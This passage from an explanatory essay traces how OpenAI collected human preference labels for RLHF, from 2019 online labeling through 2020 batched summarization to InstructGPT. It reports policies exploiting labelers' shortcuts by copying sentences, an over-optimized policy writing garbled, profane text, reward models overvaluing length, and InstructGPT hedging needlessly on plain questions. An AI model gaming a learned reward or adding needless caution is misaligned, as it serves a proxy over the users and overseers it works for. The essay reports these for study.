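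Up to this point the labelers were following their instructions, and one useful result was that the summaries were mostly accurate. The authors judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained policies accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from versions of GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries.

But labelers also preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, even though OpenAI's researchers found the human summaries accurate and thought they conveyed the overall message better. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained policy on 55% of posts and 60% of articles. OpenAI suspected that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking a paraphrase takes longer because it requires understanding both texts. *Learning to summarize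 with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired a few contractors on flat hourly pay for its next summarization project, which gave them less reason to hurry.

The shortcut makes the comparison between online and single-batch labels harder to interpret, because Scale's labelers also chose the winners. If the online policy copied more, they might have preferred it for that alone, and the 64% would partly measure how well it had learned their habit. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same workforce that trained it. But it also notes inaccuracies in the single-batch summaries, which suggest that some of the online policy's lead was real.

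Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize the copying because online labeling made quality control harder. This explains only part of the failure, because instructions that don't mention copying have the same gap when labels are collected in a batch. But with a batch, the lab can read a few hundred answers, notice the pattern and correct the instructions before any policy trains on the labels.

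### Three complaints and a proposal

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" lists software complexity as the first drawback of live labeling. The system interleaved label collection, reward model training and policy training in one process, which was much more complicated to build than three separate programs. A bug in any part broke the whole training run.

Debugging the machine learning was also awkward, because the researchers could not easily improve one part, such as the reward model, while everything around it kept changing. They often had to switch to fixed data to find a fault, return to online training, and repeat this when the next fault appeared.

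The researchers also struggled to keep label quality high over long periods. Scale had to adapt its checks to the fast turnaround, and even then, they often learned of a drop in quality only after a training run ended.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed batched labeling as the right middle ground between collecting all labels before training and collecting them during it. The first batch would contain outputs from the original language model, and each later batch would contain outputs from the latest policy. After each batch, the lab would train a reward model from scratch on all the labels so far, then keep it fixed while training the policy.

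With 60,000 labels in four equal batches, for instance, the lab would train four successive reward models instead of 20, on 15,000, 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000 labels. The online system already kept its reward model fixed between retrainings, so batches would lengthen that interval. More importantly, training would stop at the end of each interval, so the vendor could take days to finish a batch, remove poor labelers and replace their answers before the lab used any of the labels. The researchers could also work on the reward model alone, using labels that didn't change from day to day.

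Batches also make it easier to choose which outputs people should label. The lab trains the policy by reinforcement learning, but it uses the labels only to train the reward model, which is ordinary supervised learning. It can therefore use existing methods to pick a whole batch of informative examples, such as those the current reward model is most uncertain about.

Ziegler and colleagues had a precedent in a chatbot project at Facebook AI Research. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a small model to answer questions and improve from a teacher's feedback. They expected a live system with many human teachers to be hard to manage, because the copies of the model talking to different people would have to be synchronized somehow. They thought it would be easier to have one version of the model answer a large set of questions and collect the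 feedback together.

They tried this first with a simulated teacher. When the model trained continuously, the number of answers it gave between updates made little difference. They then used batches as large as the whole dataset. The model answered every question, trained on the feedback until it stopped improving, and answered again. With one method, which trained the model to repeat the answers the teacher had marked correct, accuracy rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the sixth.

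Another method, which learned by predicting the teacher's written comments, was unstable, with accuracy of 100% in the third round, 30% in the fourth, 100% in the fifth and 29% in the sixth. The model had become so accurate that a new batch contained hardly any wrong answers, and after training on almost nothing but praise, it predicted the same response every time. Giving equal weight to different kinds of comment kept accuracy at 96% or above. Comparison labels could cause the same problem if each reward model is trained on only the newest batch. The plan to retrain on all earlier labels should reduce this risk, since the first batch contains many bad outputs.

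Li and colleagues then collected written feedback on 10,000 answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The feedback improved the model, but it was a single batch collected on one version of the model, so only the simulations compared large batches with continuous updates. The questions also had known answers. The project is good evidence that batches can work, but weaker evidence about their drawbacks when the task is as subjective as judging a summary.

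### A reversed sign overnight

One failure in the 2019 project came from a coding bug rather than from poor labeling. While reorganizing the code for the happy-continuation task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to write what the reward model scored lowest. This would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole formula also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which canceled the first reversal and kept the penalty working. The policy therefore learned to write text that was fluent but scored as badly as possible.

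Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its mood was happy. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening lines were innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production. Labelers were well placed to use one because online labeling showed them the policy's latest outputs during training. Without it, they could only rank the explicit outputs low, and with the reward's sign reversed, a more accurate reward model would only steer the policy more precisely toward such outputs.

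With batched labeling, the lab would lose this chance to notice a spoiled run, because nobody compares outputs during training. It would need automatic alarms or a person who reads samples as training goes on. A spoiled run would waste computing time but no labels, because the next batch would not have started.

### Choosing quality over freshness

Ziegler and colleagues gave up online labeling, even though it had scored better on summaries, because they believed that poor data limited their results and that online labeling made the data worse. The models' copying supports this view, because if labelers follow the wrong criterion, showing them fresher outputs only helps the policy satisfy that criterion more exactly. The weak benefit of extra labels in the human evaluations is also consistent with it, though noise could explain that too.

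Some of the disagreement came from the task and would remain under any schedule. When one summary omits a key point and another gets a name wrong, honest labelers, including the authors, differ on which is worse. The authors suggested asking people to describe or correct a problem with a summary. Two labelers who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each found a real one, which would make careless work easier to spot.

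The researchers did not test batched labeling in this project. They compared fresh outputs with old ones, using fast quality control for both, and never tried slower checks. They therefore preferred batches on the untested expectation that better checking would help more than less fresh outputs would hurt. This was reasonable, since a policy trained on several batches gets newer labels than one trained on a single batch and should keep some of the online policy's advantage. The preference for fresh outputs, which was part of the case for online labeling, also survived in later practice. Lambert describes a common assumption that the best preference data comes from recent checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model in training, and a batch can consist entirely of outputs from those checkpoints.

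## Reddit summaries in 2020: labeling moves entirely to batches

OpenAI put the plan for batches into practice in its next summarization project, by Stiennon and colleagues. The team included six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper. To get better labels, they moved entirely to batched labeling and began training and supervising the labelers themselves.

The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 35 words. The policy started as a supervised model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. These summaries were also the standard for judging the results. The main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 774 million in the GPT-2 model of 2019.

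### Hiring and training the labelers

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements with them before drafting guidelines for a larger group.

That group included about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Some came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and others from Scale and Lionbridge, two labeling services. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and most had a university degree. OpenAI paid all the contractors by the hour.

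New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. Labelers were paid by the hour, but the speed requirement still put some pressure on them to work quickly.

The researchers also built their own labeling website. It gave every labeler a profile, so the researchers could assign different comparisons to different people, and it had space for explanations and for complaints about a question. Labelers asked questions and discussed difficult comparisons with one another in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes video-called individual labelers to discuss disagreements.

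### One comparison from start to finish

A labeler first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the researchers called a naive interpretation. Someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous, because they know what it is supposed to mean. The labeler then compared the summaries and recorded on a 9-point scale which one was better and how confident they were.

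The data that Stiennon and colleagues released include a comparison about a car accident. A Reddit user asks how to get an investigation under Dutch law into the speed of a driver who hit the user's car at an intersection. The policy's summary mentions "2-3m damage", but in the post the car slid two to three meters. The summary also leaves unclear who was driving too fast, and the labeler wrote about it, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The labeler found the human-written summary unclear too, but preferred it and entered a confidence of 8.

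Each stored record contains the post, both summaries, the notes, the choice and the confidence. It also has a code for the labeler, the batch number and the name of the policy that generated each summary. Researchers can later use these fields to remove one person's labels, compare batches, or count the labels involving a particular policy.

Labeling was slow. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours for the 64,832 comparisons, each labeler averaged at most about 32 an hour, or roughly one every two minutes. In 2019, Scale's freelancers had together supplied about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, the whole 2020 dataset would have taken about 13 hours.

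### What the guidelines left to practice

The guidelines explained Reddit slang, gave worked examples and listed the six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance. They set no strict rules for weighing one quality against another ("there aren't hard and fast rules").

For example, in one comparison that the researchers picked out as difficult, the post describes a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. She is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. Summary A reports doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law.

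The researchers considered summary A inaccurate because the woman never explicitly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. They considered summary B accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. Of seven labelers, four chose A and three chose B. Essence comes before accuracy in the guidelines, which favors A, but they don't specify how much inaccuracy is acceptable in a summary that gives a better overall picture.

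The researchers gave stricter instructions when they asked for ratings of one quality at a time. On the 1 to 7 scale for accuracy, a summary with any statement not in the post, however small, could score at most 5. This rule is easy to apply to accuracy alone, but it doesn't settle whether a small error is worse than an important omission.

Labelers therefore had to learn the trade-offs from feedback on their own work. Most comparisons went to one person, but other labelers also answered 10% to 20% of each person's questions. Unlike gold questions, these shared questions needed no agreed answer. After a batch, the researchers could compare the answers, use the agreement rates as a rough measure of quality, and show labelers where they disagreed so they could improve.

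The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to check each labeler's judgment against their own. They also worked out how confident each labeler had to be for the researchers to expect to agree with that person 80% of the time. They tested candidate reward models only on labels above this threshold when choosing between them. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

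A vendor that had to return an answer within half an hour could not have done all this. According to a summary in an online discussion of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the main benefit of batches is practical. For example, a lab can analyze a large set of answers together.

### How closely labelers agreed with the researchers

The project's best-known agreement rates come from pairs of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, because the researchers had labeled more of these than of anything else. A labeler and a researcher picked the same summary 77% of the time (±2 points), and two researchers did so 73% of the time (±4 points). These rates suggest that labelers disagreed with researchers about as often as researchers disagreed with one another. The difference between the rates is smaller than its margin of error, so it doesn't mean that labelers understood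 the task better than the researchers who designed it.

These rates exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably raises them. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Estimated agreement with researchers averaged 73% over the whole training set, with each labeler weighted by the amount of work they did.

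Correcting for chance allows a rough comparison with 2019. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues reported that an author and a Scale labeler chose the same one of four outputs 38% of the time, or 0.17 after correction. The 77% for two options in 2020 becomes 0.54, and the 73% for the whole training set becomes 0.46.

The tasks differed in more than the number of options. In 2019 people picked the best of four summaries by a model that had not been trained on human-written ones, while in 2020 they usually saw shorter summaries by models that had. Comparing labelers with researchers within the same project is safer. In 2019, two authors reached 0.48 on Reddit summaries while an author and a labeler reached 0.17, a gap that had disappeared in 2020.

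### One label each, and no filtering

Asking three people and taking the majority answer raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons that enough people had labeled.

If each of the three labelers independently agreed with the researcher 72% of the time on every item, their majority vote would agree with the researcher about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The actual improvement was about half as large. Adding labelers corrects individual mistakes, but on some comparisons everyone was probably close to guessing, and on others the labelers may have shared a view that the researcher did not.

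OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Collecting three labels for each would have reduced the dataset from about 65,000 comparisons to about 22,000 for the same amount of work. In the project's tests, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, so training on a third as many comparisons would lower it by about 1.7%. Cleaner labels might have made up for that loss, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

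Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but removing them made the model worse. Excluding labelers with lower agreement rates did not improve it either. Labels that are right somewhat more often than chance still carry information, and averaging over many labels reduces the effect of the mistakes.

Everyone in the dataset had passed the training, and OpenAI had been firing the weakest labelers along the way. The test therefore compared good labelers with slightly less good ones, so it doesn't show that checking labelers was pointless.

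Later batches were probably harder to label. Two labelers agreed 69% of the time when the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model had written both summaries. They agreed only 60% of the time (plus or minus 6 points) when both came from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback. Corrected for chance, the rates were 0.37 and 0.21. The better policy presumably made fewer obvious mistakes, so labelers had less to base a choice on. Labeling a newer policy's outputs reduces distribution shift, but each label may be noisier.

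### The check for labeler drift

Keeping old labels created another risk. If labelers gradually changed their criteria, early and late labels could contradict each other, and the reward model would train on both. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift and note that it can happen because experienced labelers change their habits or because new people join.

To detect changes in labelers' judgments between batches, the researchers included the same type of comparison in most batches: a supervised model's summary against the human-written reference. If the models and the mix of posts stay the same, the share of labelers who prefer the reference should too. The researchers found that this share remained roughly constant, within noise.

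The check requires few extra comparisons, and they also serve as training data, but it can miss small changes. The third reward model's new training data included 438 comparisons between reference summaries and those from the newest supervised model. With that sample, the share has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a shift of 3 or 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

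The check also requires every batch to compare the same two sources of summaries, but the project replaced its supervised model several times. A change in the share could then mean that the new model was better, and the share could stay constant if a better model and stricter labelers canceled each other out. The researchers could still compare batches that used the same supervised model. Even then, the check would miss changes in how labelers judged other pairs, such as a growing preference for the newest policy's style.

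### Four generations of reward models

After each batch, the researchers trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far. The paper's appendix lists the number of labels for each pair of summary sources, and the table below gives totals. The last column counts new labels where at least one summary came from a policy produced using an earlier reward model. The other new labels were for comparisons involving only supervised models' summaries and reference summaries.

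| Reward model | New labels | Total labels | Share of new labels on outputs shaped by an earlier reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 | 13% |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 | 92% |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 | 86% |

The last total is 123 short of the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI released, and the paper does not explain the difference. The third and fourth generations each included a small and a large reward model trained on the same labels.

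The first 10,790 labels helped train every generation and still made up a sixth of the last dataset. About half of them compared a reference with a summary by a supervised model of 750 million parameters, and the rest compared two summaries by that model. The project had long since replaced it. In the final dataset, 63% of the labels involved no output shaped by a reward model, so most of the labeling was closer to the single-batch arrangement than one would expect from the phrase "alternating between labeling and training". The later batches were smaller but concentrated on the outputs that earlier labels did not cover.

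Some of these outputs came from best-of-N, a method that required no training run. A supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For the second generation, labelers judged summaries that the first reward model had scored highest out of eight. This let the researchers see which summaries the reward model rated highly before using computing time on reinforcement learning. They could also make the selection stricter by increasing N, and by the fourth generation they used values up to 512.

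The last batches illustrate how labeling in rounds limits distribution shift. The researchers trained three policies against the third reward model, with different KL penalties. Two of them ended at KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0 from the supervised model, and about 9,600 of the 17,564 new labels involved their summaries. The researchers then trained the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy against the fourth reward model, and it ended at a KL divergence of 18.0. Labelers had never judged that policy's summaries for training, but they had judged thousands by policies that had moved about as far from the supervised model. Policies that move equally far can still write different summaries, because they can move in different directions.

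Since the reward model stays fixed within each round, a lab still has to limit how hard it trains the policy. OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes summaries of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. One is a reasonable restatement of his question. Another, apparently from a policy trained too hard, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later includes profanity directed at him.

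According to the paper, the researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample and picked what seemed best at the time. The first policy trained by reinforcement learning whose summaries appear in the data was trained with the first reward model, but the labels on its summaries went into the third. The researchers also improved the training settings and cleaned the data along the way, so having more labels was only part of the reason later reward models were better.

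The researchers tested the effect of quantity separately by training reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to the models' accuracy in predicting labelers' choices on held-out comparisons, so the full eightfold increase added a little over 3%. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8%. These figures don't measure how much labels on a newer policy's outputs help the next round of training, which is the main reason to collect another batch.

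### Results and the effect of length

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time. In a separate test, labelers gave its summaries a perfect score for overall quality on 45% of posts, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for a supervised model of the same size.

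Some of the advantage came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. The guidelines put conciseness fifth out of six qualities, so labelers who favored a longer but more complete summary may still have been following the guidelines.

To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then used the model to calculate the result for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's score against the references from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

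The reward model seems to have exaggerated the preference for length. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits and asked other people whether the new version was better. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses. When an edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model both preferred the new version about 89% of the time.

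A commenter in the discussion of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* objected that the labelers who judged the final results seemed to be the same people who had supplied the training labels, so they would favor a policy trained on their own taste. Ziegler and colleagues had worried about this too. The 2020 researchers checked the final evaluations against their own judgment and agreed with the labelers 73% of the time. That makes the labelers' own taste less likely to explain the result, although the researchers had also taught them what to look for.

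In a test on news articles, labelers rated the first three sentences of an article above the human-written reference summary, by 6.2 to 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers found this preference suspicious, so they looked at 143 cases and read the labelers' explanations for the 20 in which the three sentences had won by at least 3 points. In 13 of the 20, the reference had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were probably written as highlights for news site readers who had already seen the headline.

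The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. They needed the written explanations to tell, because the choices alone would have looked the same whether people read carefully or took a shortcut. The finding also makes the similar preference in 2019 weaker evidence of bad judgment, at least for news articles, because some of the human-written summaries really were poor.

### Why the results cannot be credited to batches

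One reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked whether anyone had tested the claim that offline feedback (here, feedback collected in batches) was better than online feedback. Another wrote that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution", but raised the paper's score from 2 to 6 after reading the reply.

The first reviewer was right about the gap. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy with online labels for comparison, nor one on a single batch of the same size. The 2019 results could not replace these comparisons because too much else had changed. The larger policy had almost nine times as many parameters, and all policies now started from a supervised model. The algorithm also used separate networks to write the summaries and estimate the expected reward, whereas one network had done both in 2019.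 Separate networks gave clearly higher scores in a direct test.

Much of the reduction in copying between 2019 and 2020 could have come from the starting model rather than from batches, better labels, or slower checks, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The 2019 policies had copied whole sentences from their sources, while the larger 2020 policy shared slightly fewer word pairs with the posts than the supervised model did. But Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a version of their policy that started from a supervised model, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 71% for the main version.

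It is also hard to separate the effect of batches from the effect of managing labelers more closely. Clear guidelines, hourly pay, a paid training period and a chat room are all possible with online labeling, but reviewing a whole batch before training a model on it and rereading disagreements at leisure are not. Batches made careful supervision much easier, but the paper does not estimate how much of the better agreement came from the extra time and how much from training the labelers.

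Computing costs gave OpenAI another reason to avoid online labeling. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. If training had paused whenever labels were late, as it did with the 2019 software, expensive machines would have sat idle. Each comparison took two minutes or more, so delays would have been likely unless OpenAI kept many labelers on duty.

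The project is therefore good evidence that batched labeling can work on a subjective task, which the earlier simulations at Facebook could not show. But it is only weak evidence that batches produce a better policy than online labels from equally well-trained people would.

### A second labeler for book summaries

OpenAI reused much of this setup in its next project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained models to summarize whole novels. The model first summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. This way, labelers could judge each step without reading the whole book.

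Many of the labelers had worked on the Reddit project and could reuse the training they received there. OpenAI also added a form of review in which a second labeler often gave the first detailed feedback on completed work, and the first could respond. A response can reveal that the reviewer misread the text or that the guidelines are unclear, which an agreement rate alone cannot. Responding takes time, but labelers have that time when model training isn't on hold until they answer.

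Wu and colleagues also changed the guidelines to deal with length. They asked labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. A summary of 100 tokens could then beat one of 200 even if it contained less information. Length had an insignificant effect on quality in this project, so the researchers didn't need to correct for it afterwards.

To save reading time, labelers often compared up to three pairs among three summaries of the same passage. The researchers again trained on all past labels in each cycle of labeling and training. They left open whether training the reward model online, as OpenAI had done in 2019, would give better results.

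## InstructGPT in 2022: forty contractors and a broad range of tasks

The summarization labelers of 2020 judged one kind of text on six qualities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used much the same method to train GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to follow almost any kind of instruction. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

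Most of the instructions came from OpenAI's customers. About 46% were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 4% were requests for a summary. The researchers made up examples of typical requests, such as one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach and one for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Some real requests were on controversial or sensitive topics. No short list of qualities could cover such varied requests, so more depended on the labelers' judgment and on how OpenAI chose them.

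### Four tests and a small team

OpenAI recruited candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and tested them in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs that the researchers had already labeled. They ranked several outputs for customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech.

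The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Nobody can score a self-assessment objectively, so the researchers used their judgment to make the final selection from anonymized results. They wanted a team that could recognize offensive content about many kinds of people, but they could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they had added the question about cultural groups.

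The cutoff for ranking looks demanding because in 2020, OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with one another on only 73% of two-way summary comparisons, although the tasks are too different to compare closely. The cutoff also selected people who already tended to judge as the researchers did.

OpenAI hired about 40 people, half as many as had worked on the Reddit summaries. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with full-time labelers, and they reused the training period and shared chat room from the 2020 project. Because the requests were so varied, labelers must often have met cases that the guidelines did not mention. When one of them asked about such a case in the chat room, everyone could read the answer.

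The disadvantage was that the labelers were a narrow group. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, though dissatisfied labelers may have been less likely to answer.

### Three sets of prompts, two of them labeled

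People worked on only some of the prompts that OpenAI used for training.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | An order for 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The supervised model learned to imitate the demonstrations. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions, so labelers had to write most of the demonstration prompts themselves. They invented some freely and based others on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

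The figure of 12,725 overstates how much the labelers wrote. Labelers sometimes wrote one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, and several example tweets with answers. A program then made each example into a separate training prompt, with the other examples as context. Half of the demonstrations for labelers' own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens.

In early 2021, OpenAI released the first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations from an early round of labeling. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. The researchers used these prompts in later rounds of labeling, after removing near-duplicates, limiting each customer to about 200 prompts and filtering out personal information.

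Labelers then ranked outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated about 256,000 outputs for the 31,144 prompts in the last row, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them all. Nobody labeled these outputs for training. For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 originally used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

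Ouyang and colleagues describe labeling and policy training as repeatable steps, with each new batch of outputs coming from the current best policy. In practice, most of their comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, and a smaller, unreported share involved policies trained by reinforcement learning. As in the 2020 project, batches of newer outputs played a smaller part than readers might expect from the description of the method.

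Fresh labels therefore gave InstructGPT limited protection against distribution shift. Training also used a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from the supervised model, which already followed instructions fairly well. The good results fit the earlier argument that a language model needs fresh labels less than an untrained Atari player does. But the researchers did not train a comparable policy with more labels on recent outputs, so nobody knows how much those labels might have helped.

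### Up to 36 pairs from one ranking

Ziegler and colleagues had asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs. A pick establishes that one output beats each of the other three, which makes three pairs, but gives no order among those three. A full ranking of K outputs gives

number of pairs = K(K − 1) / 2

so four outputs yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

Ranking reduces how much labelers have to read. A labeler who ranks nine outputs reads the prompt and each output once, and the ranking gives 36 pairs. If the lab instead sent those pairs to labelers one at a time, they would have to read 72 outputs and return to the prompt 36 times. Ranking K outputs yields (K − 1)/2 pairs per output read, which is 1.5 for four outputs and 4 for nine, compared with 0.5 for separate comparisons.

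With 33,207 prompts, the rankings could produce between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, compared with 64,832 in the 2020 dataset. The actual number of InstructGPT training pairs was somewhat lower because the researchers encouraged labelers to mark outputs of similar quality as tied and left tied pairs out of the training data.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs contain less information than 36 separate comparisons. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and about 18.5 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one order, so the pairs contain at most about half the information that 36 unrelated comparisons could. Errors also spread, because a labeler who misreads one output and puts it last instead of first gets eight pairs wrong.

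Before ranking the outputs, labelers rated each one separately for quality, from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. Each extra output added to the time this took, so the saving in total labor was smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

The researchers first trained the reward model on a single dataset of shuffled pairs from all prompts, but it overfitted after one pass, predicting its training data well but doing worse on new examples. With nine outputs per prompt, each output appears in eight pairs. If those pairs are scattered through the dataset, one pass adjusts the model to the same text eight times, and the model can start to memorize individual outputs instead of learning what makes an output good. Going through the data more than once also caused overfitting.

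The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example:

loss for one prompt = −(average of log P(higher-ranked output preferred to lower-ranked output) over all its pairs)

Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the score difference. Suppose the reward model gives four outputs the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, in the same order as the labeler's ranking. Three pairs differ by 1 and have a loss of about 0.31 each, two differ by 2 and have a loss of about 0.13 each, and one differs by 3 and has a loss of about 0.05. The average over all six is about 0.21. The program adjusts the model once per batch of 64 prompts, using the average from each prompt. Because it averages each prompt's losses instead of adding them, a prompt with nine outputs has no more weight than one with four.

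Each output now affects one adjustment per pass, and Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data. The method also takes less computation, because the program scores each output once and reuses the score in every pair. Anyone who later trains on such labels needs to know which pairs came from the same ranking. Storing them as unconnected pairs risks the same overfitting, and the number of pairs overstates how much judging people did.

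### Labeling guidelines as policy

The researchers revised the guidelines throughout the project, either to clarify confusing passages or because they had a better idea of what they wanted to measure. Their most consequential choice was how labelers should handle conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

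If a user asked for a persuasive article claiming that a safe vaccine causes infertility, labelers applying the training priority would tend to prefer a fluent article to a refusal. The evaluation priority would lead them to prefer the refusal.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for these would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which depends on the application. A model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. They left the problem to later work, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

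This reversal matters to anyone who reuses labels. Stiennon and colleagues had worried that labelers might change their criteria without anyone noticing, but here the researchers changed the criteria on purpose. Unless the lab records the guideline version with each label, later users can't tell which priority the labeler was told to follow. If they pooled the evaluation labels with the training labels, they would train a reward model on two conflicting policies.

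As an exception, the evaluation guidelines allowed a slightly less truthful or harmless output to win if it was much more helpful and the task did not involve high stakes, as medical advice and loan applications do. In borderline cases, labelers asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. These rules settle how an assistant ought to behave, so someone could follow them perfectly and still object to them.

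Early in the project, labelers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because labelers saw the prompt and the output but not the application, so they had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the output. Toxic text from a customer service chatbot could hurt someone, but a developer building a filter might need the same text as an example of what to block.

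Labelers instead answered narrower questions about the output itself, such as whether it contained sexual content, denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. People can answer these questions more consistently. But the researchers now decided which features counted as signs of harm, which each labeler had previously decided case by case.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's unnecessary hedging came partly from telling labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. If labelers rank cautious answers higher, the reward model can learn to score cautious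 wording highly, and the policy then uses that wording even when the answer is plain. The researchers didn't test this by training a model without the instruction.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer and then offered several theories. The evaluation guidelines ruled out this kind of response. They give the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail, where the output should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. The researchers attribute the mistake mainly to the training data having too few prompts with false premises. Even a clear rule can have little effect on a model if labelers rarely see cases it applies to.

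### Whose preferences the model learned

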